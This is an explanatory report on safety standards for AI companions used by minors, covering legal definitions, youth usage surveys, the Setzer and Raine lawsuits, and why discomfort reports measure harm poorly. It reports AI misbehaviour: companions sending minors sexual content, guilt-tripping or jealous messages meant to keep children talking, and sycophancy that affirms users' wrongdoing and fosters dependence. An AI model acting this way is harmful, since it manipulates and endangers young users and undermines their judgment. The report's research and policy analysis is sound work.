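# Safety standards for conversational AI companions used by minors

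## AI companions, their young users and what a safety standard does

An AI companion is a conversational system designed or used for a continuing social relationship. The user talks to it as they would to a friend, confidant, partner or fictional character. Companies market Replika, Nomi and Character.AI for this purpose. An ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers questions and carries out tasks, which doesn't require a continuing relationship. Many users of both are minors (people under 18). Since 2024, the deaths of several young users and the lawsuits that followed have led legislators to ask what these systems may do when the user is a child, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

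Companions are harder to distinguish from ordinary chatbots than those examples suggest. The distinction matters because a rule for companions applies only to systems that count as companions. Much of the difficulty comes from how the systems work.

### How software sustains a relationship

Today's chatbots are built around a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and generates a reply by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. The model itself retains nothing between conversations, so the software around it provides the continuity. This software gives the model a persona, which is a description of a character's name, temperament, history and way of talking, placed before the user's words. It also keeps a memory of facts and summaries from earlier conversations, adds whatever seems relevant to the text the model processes,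 and sends notifications while the user is away.

Suppose a girl tells her AI companion on Sunday that she dreads Tuesday's audition. The software saves a note, and on Tuesday evening it sends her a message asking how it went. When she answers, the software gives the model the companion's persona, the note and her reply. The model then generates roughly what a friend who had remembered would say, so it seems to her that somebody has been thinking about her since Sunday.

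Few of these features are unique to companion apps. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, reported in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that developers across the industry now train their models towards an appealing persona. OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and Anthropic describes cultivating a "warm relationship" with users while wanting them not to mistake it for more than it is. A general chatbot with its memory switched on therefore has most of the features a companion needs. Because a companion combines separate features, legislators can regulate them separately. A rule could, for example, forbid unprompted messages to a 13-year-old without regulating the model itself.

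### Defining a companion by label, use or capability

A 14-year-old boy might open an account with a general chatbot for help with algebra, then end up telling it about his day every night and calling it his friend. Whether the law should treat the chatbot as a companion depends on how "companion" is defined.

One approach defines a companion chatbot by its marketed purpose. The glossary in the JCOTS study describes it as AI "designed and marketed specifically to offer emotional support or social interaction". The boy's chatbot doesn't meet that definition. Under this approach, a provider knows at launch whether the rule applies, and a parent can often tell from the app store. But it misses much of the companion use of other chatbots. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and the "companion" they preferred was ChatGPT, at 78%. It also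 cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship. JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companions and other chatbots used as companions is not meaningful for policy.

That goes a little too far, given JCOTS's own evidence. JCOTS describes a study of how chatbots responded to adolescent mental health emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2% of the time. So the "companion" label does indicate something about risk, though it is a poor guide to which chatbots young people use.

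Defining a companion by actual use gives the opposite answer for the boy, and it fits what most people worry about, which is the relationship rather than how the product is presented. But to know that he uses the chatbot as a friend, the company has to inspect or automatically classify the conversations he would most want kept private. The answer also changes over time. JCOTS describes a six-month qualitative study whose participants often went through "relational drift", in which exchanges about tasks gradually became more intimate. It would be hard to say when the boy's algebra helper became a companion, and the same product is not a companion for his sister, who asks it about French verbs.

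California's SB 243, which became law in 2025, defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The definition covers an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It mentions anthropomorphic features, meaning traits that invite people to attribute human feelings or intentions to a machine, and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. On a plain reading, the boy's chatbot probably met this definition even before he confided anything to it.

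The lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter were quick to call California's definition broad in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*. The exemptions listed by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims include customer service and technical support bots, along with stand-alone voice-command devices, but an all-purpose assistant does not fit comfortably into either group. New York passed a narrower law earlier in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, while California's mentions neither.

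The drawback of a capability test is that it also brings the sister's French tutor under the companion rules. That seems acceptable for a binding rule, because the provider can work out its obligations from its own product without reading anyone's messages. Use is the better guide to what young people actually do, and a researcher who counts only apps marketed as companions will miss the boy.

### How many minors use them

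The problem of definition also affects the statistics. The headline figures in the main 2026 surveys cover chatbots, AI in general, or chatbots and companions together, so the wording of each question matters as much as the percentage.

The widest recent count comes from the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026), whose October census of young Americans' media habits surveyed a nationally representative 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It asked about their free time and gave "chatbots and companions" as examples of generative AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) breaks down the results. About 65% had used AI in their free time, including 77% of teenagers, and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly. Among 9-year-olds, 36% had used it, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. Only 11% of the teenagers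 who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", which makes mass infatuation seem unlikely, though it may only mean that most of them use it as a tool.

Another Common Sense Media survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included questions more closely related to companionship. In March, researchers questioned 1,204 people aged 9 to 17, first showing them a definition of AI whose examples included ChatGPT, search summaries and writing aids but no companion apps. Of those surveyed, 86% used AI in some form. Among these users, 37% had at some point used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", rising from 29% of those aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Only 13% of all users did so weekly or more often. When all the children were asked whom they would go to first with such problems, 5% chose an AI chatbot, compared with 56% for a trusted adult and 32% for a friend.

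The Pew Research Center's numbers are lower. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. They asked whether the teenagers ever used "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", which groups two general assistants with a companion app. Of all the teenagers, 64% said yes, 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% had used one "to get emotional support or advice".

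If Common Sense Media's percentages are recalculated for all teenagers, not just users, roughly 35% of those aged 13 to 15 and 44% of those aged 16 and 17 have discussed feelings or problems with AI, about three times Pew's 12%. Half a year of growth may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. Pew's wording requires teenagers to admit to seeking "emotional support", while Common Sense Media's "personal problems" can include a single complaint about a teacher, and its question about frequency also counts people who did it once.

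Broader survey wording produces even larger numbers. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for school and also as companions or in moments of distress. Using a chatbot in distress need not involve friendship. One 15-year-old, for example, told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives the best-known figure, 72% of teenagers. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi warned in the Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* that this figure may be slightly inflated because some respondents may have counted any chatbot. Gallup has since studied young people's relationships online,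 in person and with AI (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

These percentages suggest that most American teenagers use systems capable of companionship, and that between an eighth and two-fifths of them have turned to one about an emotional matter. The share who maintain a relationship with one must be smaller, but none of the percentages measures it separately.

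### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the product's design had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial on what caused his death.

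Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT went from helping with his schoolwork to being his closest confidant, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts instead of steering him towards people who could help. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

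Setzer was using a companion app and Raine a general chatbot, so a law that defined companions by how they are marketed would have covered only Setzer's. Neither case shows how often such harm occurs or what share of it the software causes. JCOTS found little evidence of population-level causal links between design features and emotional harm. It still recommended legislation, on the grounds that the worst harms were severe and that companies had not shown enough commitment to safety on their own.

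Many legislators had already reached that view. By the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, more than 30 American states had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws. Legislators emphasized minors partly because of the deaths and partly for political reasons. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety, so several states focused their bills on that.

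### What a safety standard contains

A safety standard is a rule that states what a system must or must not do. It must also specify what it covers, the threshold at which an obligation begins or a breach occurs, how to test compliance, who is responsible for failures, and how it will be enforced.

The example of the boy and his algebra helper shows the problem of coverage, which is whether a standard applies to a product at all. The thresholds that trigger an operator's duties get less attention and can matter more. A September 2025 California Legislature analysis of SB 243 describes two. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and it owes further duties to a user whom it "knows is a minor". More than a third of American 9-year-olds have used services that officially exclude them, and an operator that has never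 learned a child's age may owe that child none of the extra protection, even if its product clearly fits the definition of a companion.

Testing is the weakest part of current practice. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. The comparison of responses to adolescent emergencies suggests what a test could look like. Researchers present many systems with the same situations and score the replies against a criterion set in advance. This works for a crisis because experts can largely agree on what a good reply contains. There is no equally obvious criterion for a friendship that goes on too long. To enforce a standard, a regulator may impose fines, or the law may let injured people sue. The California Legislature chose the second approach in SB 243, which allows a civil action by anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because an operator did not comply.

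Proposals for minors fall into three broad kinds, which can be combined. An access rule limits who may use a companion. A law adopting Common Sense Media's recommendation that no one under 18 use one would be an access rule. A conduct rule governs what a companion may say or do, or how a company may design it. A duty of care requires a provider to take reasonable steps to protect its users from foreseeable harm, but largely leaves the provider to work out what those steps are.

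## What young users' discomfort can and cannot show

Any safety standard for AI companions needs a way to tell when a product has harmed a child. A child's discomfort after a conversation seems to be a sign that something went wrong, and a regulator could count such cases and penalize companies that have too many. According to a figure available since July 2025, about a third of American teenagers who use AI companions have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) called this a "stunning stat". The figure is sound, but it could be evidence that the products are bad or, on the opposite reading, that the teenagers are sensible.

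### The 2025 survey

The figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report based on the same survey that found 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between April 30 and May 14, 2025. It recruited 719 of them through randomly selected households, and the other 341 came from a commercial panel whose members volunteer for surveys. The margin of error was plus or minus 4.2 percentage points for the whole sample and may be wider for smaller groups, such as companion users.

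Respondents first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal. The definition gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and included ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them that way. By this definition, 758 of the teenagers had used a companion, and NORC asked them, "Have you ever felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion has said or done?" Of these users, 66% said never and 34% said yes (19% once or twice, 9% occasionally and 6% frequently).

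Roughly 258 of the teenagers surveyed had felt uncomfortable, about 145 of them only once or twice and about 45 frequently. Counting those who have never tried a companion, about one in four American teenagers has felt this discomfort.

Answers to the question don't show what caused the discomfort. A boy who received a sexual message and a boy who thought a joke was creepy give the same answer. The answers also don't show how bad the experience was, because the options measure only frequency, so a single terrifying exchange ("once or twice") ranks below mild awkwardness every evening ("frequently"). There is no follow-up about what the teenager did next, such as closing the app, arguing, telling a parent or carrying on as before.

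The word "ever" causes another problem. A girl who tried a companion for ten minutes and a girl who has talked to one daily for a year each count as one user, though the second has had far more chances to run into something unpleasant. The 34% therefore cannot show how often conversations go wrong or which products are worse. Robb and Mann call for research into particular platforms and the content of conversations.

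### What newer surveys asked

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. Robb's slide presentation *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, from November 2025 or later, still relied on the 2025 result. However, two surveys from early 2026 come close to repeating the question.

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in Australia, conducted in February and March for the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. The researchers gave the 1,539 children who had used an AI assistant or companion a list of feelings and asked how often an AI had made them feel each one. At some point, 14% had felt "unsafe or uncomfortable" and 47% had felt at least one negative emotion, most commonly confusion (36%), annoyance, frustration or anger (26%), and worry or anxiety (20%). Positive feelings were more common, at 85%.

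The difference between 14% and 34% does not show that Australian children are better off, or that companions improved within a year. Only 8% of the Australian children had ever used a product marketed as a companion, so most were describing ChatGPT and similar assistants. They could also choose more precise answers, such as embarrassed or upset, whereas American teenagers in 2025 had only "uncomfortable" to cover everything.

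The other survey is Common Sense Media's March 2026 study of Americans aged 9 to 17. The researchers asked the 823 children who had used AI chatbots whether one had ever said or shown something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Of these children, 17% said yes and 8% said it had happened more than once. The rate was 16% among those aged 9 to 12 and 21% among those aged 16 and 17. The question measures how children judged the content rather than how they felt about it, so a 16-year-old may have said yes because of a story he knew was too explicit for his age but didn't mind.

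### Kinds of discomfort

Discomfort here means any unpleasant feeling during or after a conversation with a companion. It covers at least seven different experiences. Some suggest that the product has done harm, while others suggest that a safeguard in the product or the user's own caution is working. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of discomfort | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
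| Sexual or frightening content | A 13-year-old asks for a bedtime story and gets a description of a sex act | Harm |
| An unwanted change of role | A character playing an older brother starts flirting with a 14-year-old | Harm |
| Guilt at leaving | A girl types "goodnight" and the companion replies that it will be lonely without her | Harm |
| Being reminded that the system is artificial | A boy is describing a row with his father when a notice appears that he is talking to software | A working defence in the product |
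| Unease about one's own use | A girl notices that she has talked to a companion every night for two weeks and hasn't called her best friend | A working defence in the user |
| Being contradicted | A companion replies to a boy's complaint about his sister by suggesting that he was unfair to her | Neither |
| Eeriness | A companion brings up the name of a dead grandmother whom the user mentioned once, months ago | Neither |

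Most of these can change category depending on the details. A teenager who asks for a horror story wants to be frightened, and the discomfort is part of the fun. With sexual content, Herbert and colleagues found that 4% of the teenage users had chatted with an AI about kissing or sex, and 3% had received a sexual image or video, but the researchers couldn't tell how many had asked for it. A curious 15-year-old who did ask may feel no discomfort. The absence of discomfort doesn't settle whether the company behaved properly, since Australian rules that took effect just after the survey require AI services to keep sexually explicit chat from anyone under 18, whether or not it upsets them.

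The Australian survey also suggests how common possessive behaviour is. Of all users, 8% said an AI had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% that it had suggested it was the only one that understood them, and 4% that it had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it. Another 3% said it had claimed to be jealous of the time they spent with friends or family. Such behaviour might make a child feel guilty about leaving, and some companion apps do answer a goodbye with a message that appeals to guilt. These percentages are small, but they are more useful to a regulator than a larger percentage that describes only a feeling, because they describe what the AI did.

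Unease about one's own use is harder to interpret. Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, nearly all of them under 18. The personal impact they reported most often, at 11%, was becoming "too reliant" on an AI tool. The survey did not define "reliant", so some of them probably meant relying on it for homework, and only 2.6% used companions. The respondents were also volunteers, and Netsafe does not present them as nationally representative. Still, a girl who worries that she depends on a companion has noticed something important. If the worry leads her to cut down, it has protected her, but if she worries every night and carries on, it looks more like a symptom of dependence.

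A young user's report that a companion disagreed with them or felt eerie is hard to interpret without the transcript. Some people argue that adolescents need a degree of disagreement to develop, and a companion that never contradicted anyone would hardly be safe. But 4% of the Australian users said an AI had been mean to them or called them names, and a boy could describe either disagreement or insults as "it made me feel bad about myself". A child who finds a companion eerie may be surprised by its good memory, or may have realized how much the company has stored.

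The 2025 survey question mixes these kinds of discomfort in unknown proportions and probably misses some of them. It is about something the companion had "said or done", so a girl who is uneasy about her own habits could honestly answer no. A boy annoyed by an automatic notice might or might not count it as something his companion said.

### Two readings of the same answer

One way to read the survey is as evidence against the products. Set out in steps, the argument is:

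1. About a third of teenage users have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.
2. When a teenager feels that way, the companion has usually done something that no product should do to a minor.
3. So companies have wronged a large share of their teenage users.

Common Sense Media came close to this argument when it listed the discomfort figure among findings that "underscore the risks" identified in its earlier product testing. That testing gives the second step some support. Testers easily got companions to produce sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, so it is likely that some of the uncomfortable teenagers had encountered similar content. But the argument depends on this usually being the case, and what testers can get a companion to produce is poor evidence of how often teenagers encounter it.

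The Australian results are evidence against the claim that discomfort usually signals harm. Herbert and colleagues also asked about potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions, including controlling behaviour, bullying, harmful advice, hateful remarks and sexual content, and 20% of users had experienced at least one. Since 47% had felt some negative emotion, at least 27% of users, more than half of those with negative feelings, must have felt one without experiencing anything on the list. The list doesn't cover every possible harm, and "any negative emotion" is broader than discomfort. But confusion and annoyance were the most common negative emotions, so much of what children dislike about AI seems to be ordinary bad service.

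The 34% figure is therefore weaker support than it appears for Common Sense Media's recommendation that no one under 18 use companions. These limits don't undermine the recommendation itself, which rests on the product testing and predates the survey.

The opposite reading treats discomfort as a sign of good sense:

1. About a third of teenage users have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.
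2. To feel that way, a teenager has to notice that the companion's behaviour falls short of some standard.
3. Teenagers who notice this are less likely to mistake the companion for a friend or to follow its bad advice.
4. So the uncomfortable third are, to that extent, protecting themselves.

Robb and Mann found that many teenagers were detached from AI companions. Half distrusted information or advice from companions, and 67% found conversations with them less satisfying than those with real friends. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less. These results make the second reading plausible but don't establish it. The figures for trust and satisfaction come from all 1,060 teenagers, more than a quarter of whom had never used a companion. More importantly, the report doesn't break down trust by discomfort, so it doesn't show whether the uncomfortable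 teenagers were the distrustful ones. Common Sense Media could check this with its existing data.

The step about noticing also fails for some kinds of discomfort. The girl who feels guilty about saying goodnight half believes that the companion will miss her, so her discomfort comes from too little distance from it. A frightened 13-year-old may not be comparing the companion with any standard either.

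About 45 respondents (6%) felt uncomfortable frequently, so they must have kept going back. If their discomfort was a form of critical distance, it didn't keep them away, and if it came from serious mistreatment, something else about the companion presumably drew them back. Perhaps some enjoyed frightening role-play and others felt attached to a character that sometimes upset them. A follow-up question would have been most valuable with this group.

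Both readings can be true of a single incident. If the 14-year-old is disgusted when the brother character starts flirting and deletes the app, she has shown good judgment, but the company has still exposed a child to a sexual approach from its product. Her good judgment should not excuse the company. The first reading is more relevant to a regulator because a standard governs the company's conduct. Judging that conduct requires knowing what the companion wrote, and her discomfort is only a reason to investigate.

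### Harm without discomfort

Discomfort is too broad a measure of unsafe interactions, and it also misses some of them. Robb and Mann write that the absence of reported discomfort "does not necessarily indicate safe interactions", because teenagers may not recognize that content is inappropriate for their age, may come to see worrying conversations as normal, or may be reluctant to report what made them uncomfortable. In the first two cases they have no discomfort to report, while in the third they feel discomfort that the survey does not record.

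Research on other online content suggests that children often see material that adults class as harmful without feeling bad. The Australian regulator eSafety surveyed 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 in late 2024 and early 2025 for *How common is exposure to content associated with harm among children*. The survey covered material such as hateful remarks, fight videos and encouragement of unhealthy eating. A subset of 743 children described their reactions to the most recent case or one that had affected them. Of these, 51% reported a negative emotion and 12% reported a positive one, such as interest or amusement. These findings are not about AI, and seeing a fight video is different from having a relationship with a companion.

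The survey of AI users also suggests that children can have potentially harmful interactions without feeling unsafe or uncomfortable. More children had encountered something on the list of potentially harmful interactions (20%) than had ever felt "unsafe or uncomfortable" (14%). Even if every child who felt that way had also encountered something on the list, about three in ten of those who had encountered something would never have felt that way. Some of them may have felt sad or embarrassed instead.

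The differences between groups are more informative. Herbert and colleagues found that 31% of sexually diverse teenagers, their term for those who are not straight or are still unsure, had experienced a potentially harmful interaction, compared with 16% of their straight peers. Yet the two groups reported broadly similar emotions. Children with a disability were more likely than others to report negative feelings (54% compared with 45%), but about equally likely to have experienced a potentially harmful interaction. A regulator who ranked groups by discomfort would therefore have sent help to children with a disability and overlooked sexually diverse teenagers. The sample included only 86 sexually diverse users, so the survey may have missed a real difference in their feelings, but it does not support the idea that discomfort rises with exposure to harm.

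Discomfort is also very unlikely to reveal one type of harm. If a companion's constant agreement worsens a boy's judgment, or its constant availability makes him dependent, he may most enjoy the conversations that harm him.

### A worked example

A calculation shows how these errors combine. Its numbers are invented except for the total, which matches the 34% in the 2025 survey.

Suppose a companion has 1,000 teenage users, 200 of whom encounter harmful content. Of these 200, 60% (120 users) feel uncomfortable. Of the other 800, 27.5% (220 users) also feel uncomfortable, because of eeriness, contradiction or something else. Suppose too that all 340 uncomfortable users report their discomfort.

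| | Report discomfort | Report nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met harmful content | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Met no harmful content | 220 | 580 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

There are 340 reports, of which 120, or 35%, involve harm. Meanwhile 80 of the 200 harmed users report nothing.

Reports of discomfort carry some information here, so they are a good place to start looking for users who have encountered harmful content. The chance that a given user has encountered it is 20% overall, 35% for those who report discomfort, and 12% (80 out of 660) for those who don't. An investigator who reads the conversations of the 340 users who reported discomfort will find 120 who encountered harmful content, compared with about 68 among 340 users picked at random.

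Reports of discomfort are a bad measure of how much harm there is, because very different situations can produce the same number of reports. If 100 of 1,000 users had met harmful content, and 60 of them felt uncomfortable along with 280 of the other 900, there would be 340 reports, 18% of them from users who had met harmful content. If 400 had met it, and 240 of them felt uncomfortable along with 100 of the other 600, there would also be 340 reports, but 71% would be from users who had met it. In both cases, a survey would show that 34% of users felt uncomfortable.

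Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. If the company makes its companion more flattering, the share of the 200 harmed users who feel uncomfortable might fall to 30%. Reports would then fall from 340 to 280, even though just as many teenagers met harmful content. If the company instead adds a clear reminder that the companion is software, the reminder might bother 100 users who had met nothing harmful and had not previously reported discomfort. Reports would then rise to 440. A standard that allowed at most 300 reports per 1,000 users would pass the more flattering companion but fail the one with the reminder.

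### What follows for standards that rely on complaints

The calculation generously assumed that everyone who felt uncomfortable reported it. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, only 33% of the children who had seen something inappropriate told a trusted adult the most recent time it happened, while 53% did not and 14% preferred not to say. If a third of the uncomfortable users in the example told an adult, and those who had encountered harmful content were as likely to tell as the others, adults would hear from about 40 of the 200 harmed users.

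Telling a parent is also easier than complaining to a company. Herbert and colleagues found that 52% of young users didn't know whether the AI products they had used offered a way to report content, and another 16% thought that none did. Even among those who had encountered something potentially harmful, only half knew of a reporting option on at least one product. Among children who had felt bad because of an AI, 73% of those aged 10 to 12 had told a real person at least some of the time, compared with 59% of teenagers. Teenagers, who are more likely to use companions in private, would therefore report less through a complaint system.

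Shame probably makes the worst cases the hardest to hear about. Thorn, a child protection charity, surveys 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 each year. Its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found preteens less willing than in past years to disclose an online sexual experience, often because they feared judgment. In New Zealand, Netsafe found that the main obstacles to seeking help were fear of getting into trouble, embarrassment and the belief that adults wouldn't understand the technology. Only 31% of its respondents would turn first to a parent or caregiver.

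Netsafe also runs a helpline, and its complaint totals can be misleading. The share of reports that mentioned generative AI rose from about 3 in 1,000 in 2024 to about 14 in 1,000 in the first half of 2026. Netsafe warns that the share reflects people's readiness to seek help as well as the amount of harm, so growing awareness may explain part of the increase. Companions accounted for only about 1% of the AI-related reports, but one of those concerned a nine-year-old who had sent a companion chatbot an explicit image of themselves. Staff often had no age on record for companion-app cases, so even a careful count would miss some of the youngest children.

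A standard that depends on user complaints has all these gaps. So does a law such as California's SB 243, which relies on injured users to sue, because someone has to recognize the injury before going to court. A standard that penalizes companies for the number of complaints is worse, because the easiest way to comply is to hide the reporting button.

Complaints are more useful as leads. Safety standards could require companies to investigate each one and record what the companion wrote, whether the user had asked for it, how serious it was and what the user did afterwards. The 2025 survey lacks these details, which would distinguish a sexual advance from an unwelcome opinion about a family member. To find the users who never complain, regulators need evidence that doesn't depend on how users feel. They could test companions in fixed situations, or have independent reviewers examine a random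 sample of minors' conversations, though this would intrude considerably on the minors' privacy. Robb and Mann recommend requiring companies to report both adverse incidents and "concerning interaction patterns". The second requirement could identify the 80 users in the example who don't complain, but someone would first have to decide which patterns are concerning.

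## The argument that social friction helps adolescents develop

Some of the discomfort that users report comes from being contradicted, and a regulator can't tell from a count of complaints whether a contradiction was a fault. Several psychologists argue that it can be a benefit, because teenagers learn to get on with people through social friction, meaning the disagreement, misunderstanding, criticism and delay that come with relationships. A companion that caused no friction could be too pleasant to help a child learn this.

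Suppose a 14-year-old girl makes a joke about her best friend's haircut in front of their classmates, and the friend stops speaking to her. That evening she tells her companion, which replies that she meant no harm and that her friend is being oversensitive. She feels better and doesn't message the friend. The argument against this companion has four steps:

1. Adolescents learn social skills when people react in ways they didn't expect, and when they repair the damage afterwards.
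2. AI companions remove much of that mismatch.
3. Time with companions displaces practice with people, or makes it seem less worthwhile.
4. So a safe companion should not be frictionless.

The first three steps are factual claims, and any of them could be false even if the other two are true. The fourth is the conclusion, and the first three are not enough to establish it.

### Learning from mismatch and repair

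Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defended friction in a two-page commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026). "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She added that people who get distorted feedback become less able to find their way in the real social world. According to an AI-written summary of the commentary in Michael's *Friction is Infrastructure* (2026), Perry relies partly on research into how psychotherapy progresses through breakdowns and how children develop moral reasoning by disagreeing.

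Developmental researchers explain the learning through expectancy violation, an outcome that differs from what a person expected and so prompts them to learn. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, applies the idea to people aged 13 to 18. Disagreement, embarrassment and rejection all produce such mismatches, which push teenagers to revise their assumptions and to think instead of acting out of habit. A simple formula from learning theory shows the effect:

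new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

Suppose the girl thought there was an 80% chance that her friend would laugh, and that her learning rate (how heavily she weighs the latest feedback) is 0.3. The friend doesn't laugh, so the outcome is 0. Her expectation falls to 0.8 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.56, and she'll be more careful next time. If she had first tried the joke on a companion that laughs at everything, the outcome would have been 1 and her expectation would have risen to 0.86, provided she took its laughter as evidence about people. The numbers are invented, but research cited by Neugnot-Cerioli suggests that the weight people give to feedback keeps changing during adolescence.

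The girl can learn from a lower expectation that the joke was a mistake, but not how to get her friend back. Getting her back could be an example of rupture and repair, a psychotherapy term for a relationship growing stronger because two people mend a breakdown in it. A therapist might make a clumsy remark, notice that the patient has gone quiet, and ask about it. If they talk it through, the patient learns that a relationship can survive anger. The girl could learn the same thing by apologizing. But success in therapy is weak evidence about friendships at school, because noticing ruptures is part of a therapist's job, while two 14-year-olds may simply stop being friends.

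The argument's first step is plausible, though its support is mostly indirect. Neugnot-Cerioli combines research on learning and the brain with expert consultations. She claims only that exposure to friction can help adolescents develop, which doesn't imply that more friction is better.

Bullying is a counterexample. A boy whose classmates mock him whenever he speaks also has his expectations violated. He learns that he isn't welcome and stops speaking, so he never gets the kinder reactions that would correct the lesson. Shame has a similar effect, convincing him that something is wrong with him without showing him what to do differently. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) acknowledge that moderate friction helps people but excessive friction overwhelms them, a pattern they describe as an inverted U. That curve comes from research on effort and how meaningful people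 find a task, so it can't show where a teenager's quarrels become too much. A better dividing line may be whether the friction tells a teenager something about their own behaviour and leaves them a way to put things right, as the friend's silence does and mockery usually doesn't.

### How much friction companions remove

The main evidence for the second step concerns sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its user more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the same issue of *Science* as Perry's commentary. It compared human judgments with the replies of 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, to 11,587 queries. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

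The first of three sets of queries contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Humans affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of affirmation was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, and the models endorsed 47%.

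A model's affirmation of a user's behaviour is often hard to spot. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that this behaviour seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not companion apps. This limitation matters less because most minors who confide in AI use general chatbots. The models they tested are now old, but sycophancy persists in newer ones. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their own experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported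 the user's initial leaning.

Those tests used single replies, but users have long conversations with companions. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a user talks to a model. If so, a companion that a girl has confided in for months may be more agreeable than these figures suggest.

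Biased advice is only part of what makes a companion easy to get along with. As Zohar and colleagues point out, friends expect each other to compromise, to listen when they would rather talk, and to turn up when it's inconvenient. A companion has no needs of its own, so it makes none of these demands. Companions do cause some friction by accident, such as the confusion many of the Australian children reported. But a child whose chatbot misunderstands him mostly learns to word his request better, and doesn't have to repair anyone's hurt feelings.

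### What an agreeable reply does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. The 2,405 participants were adults living in the United States, with a mean age of 38, so the results show how sycophancy can affect people whose social habits are already formed.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined a conflict in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The researchers also varied the reply's tone in the first experiment and, in the second, whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with disapproving ones,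 in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Moral trust in the adviser | Wish to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

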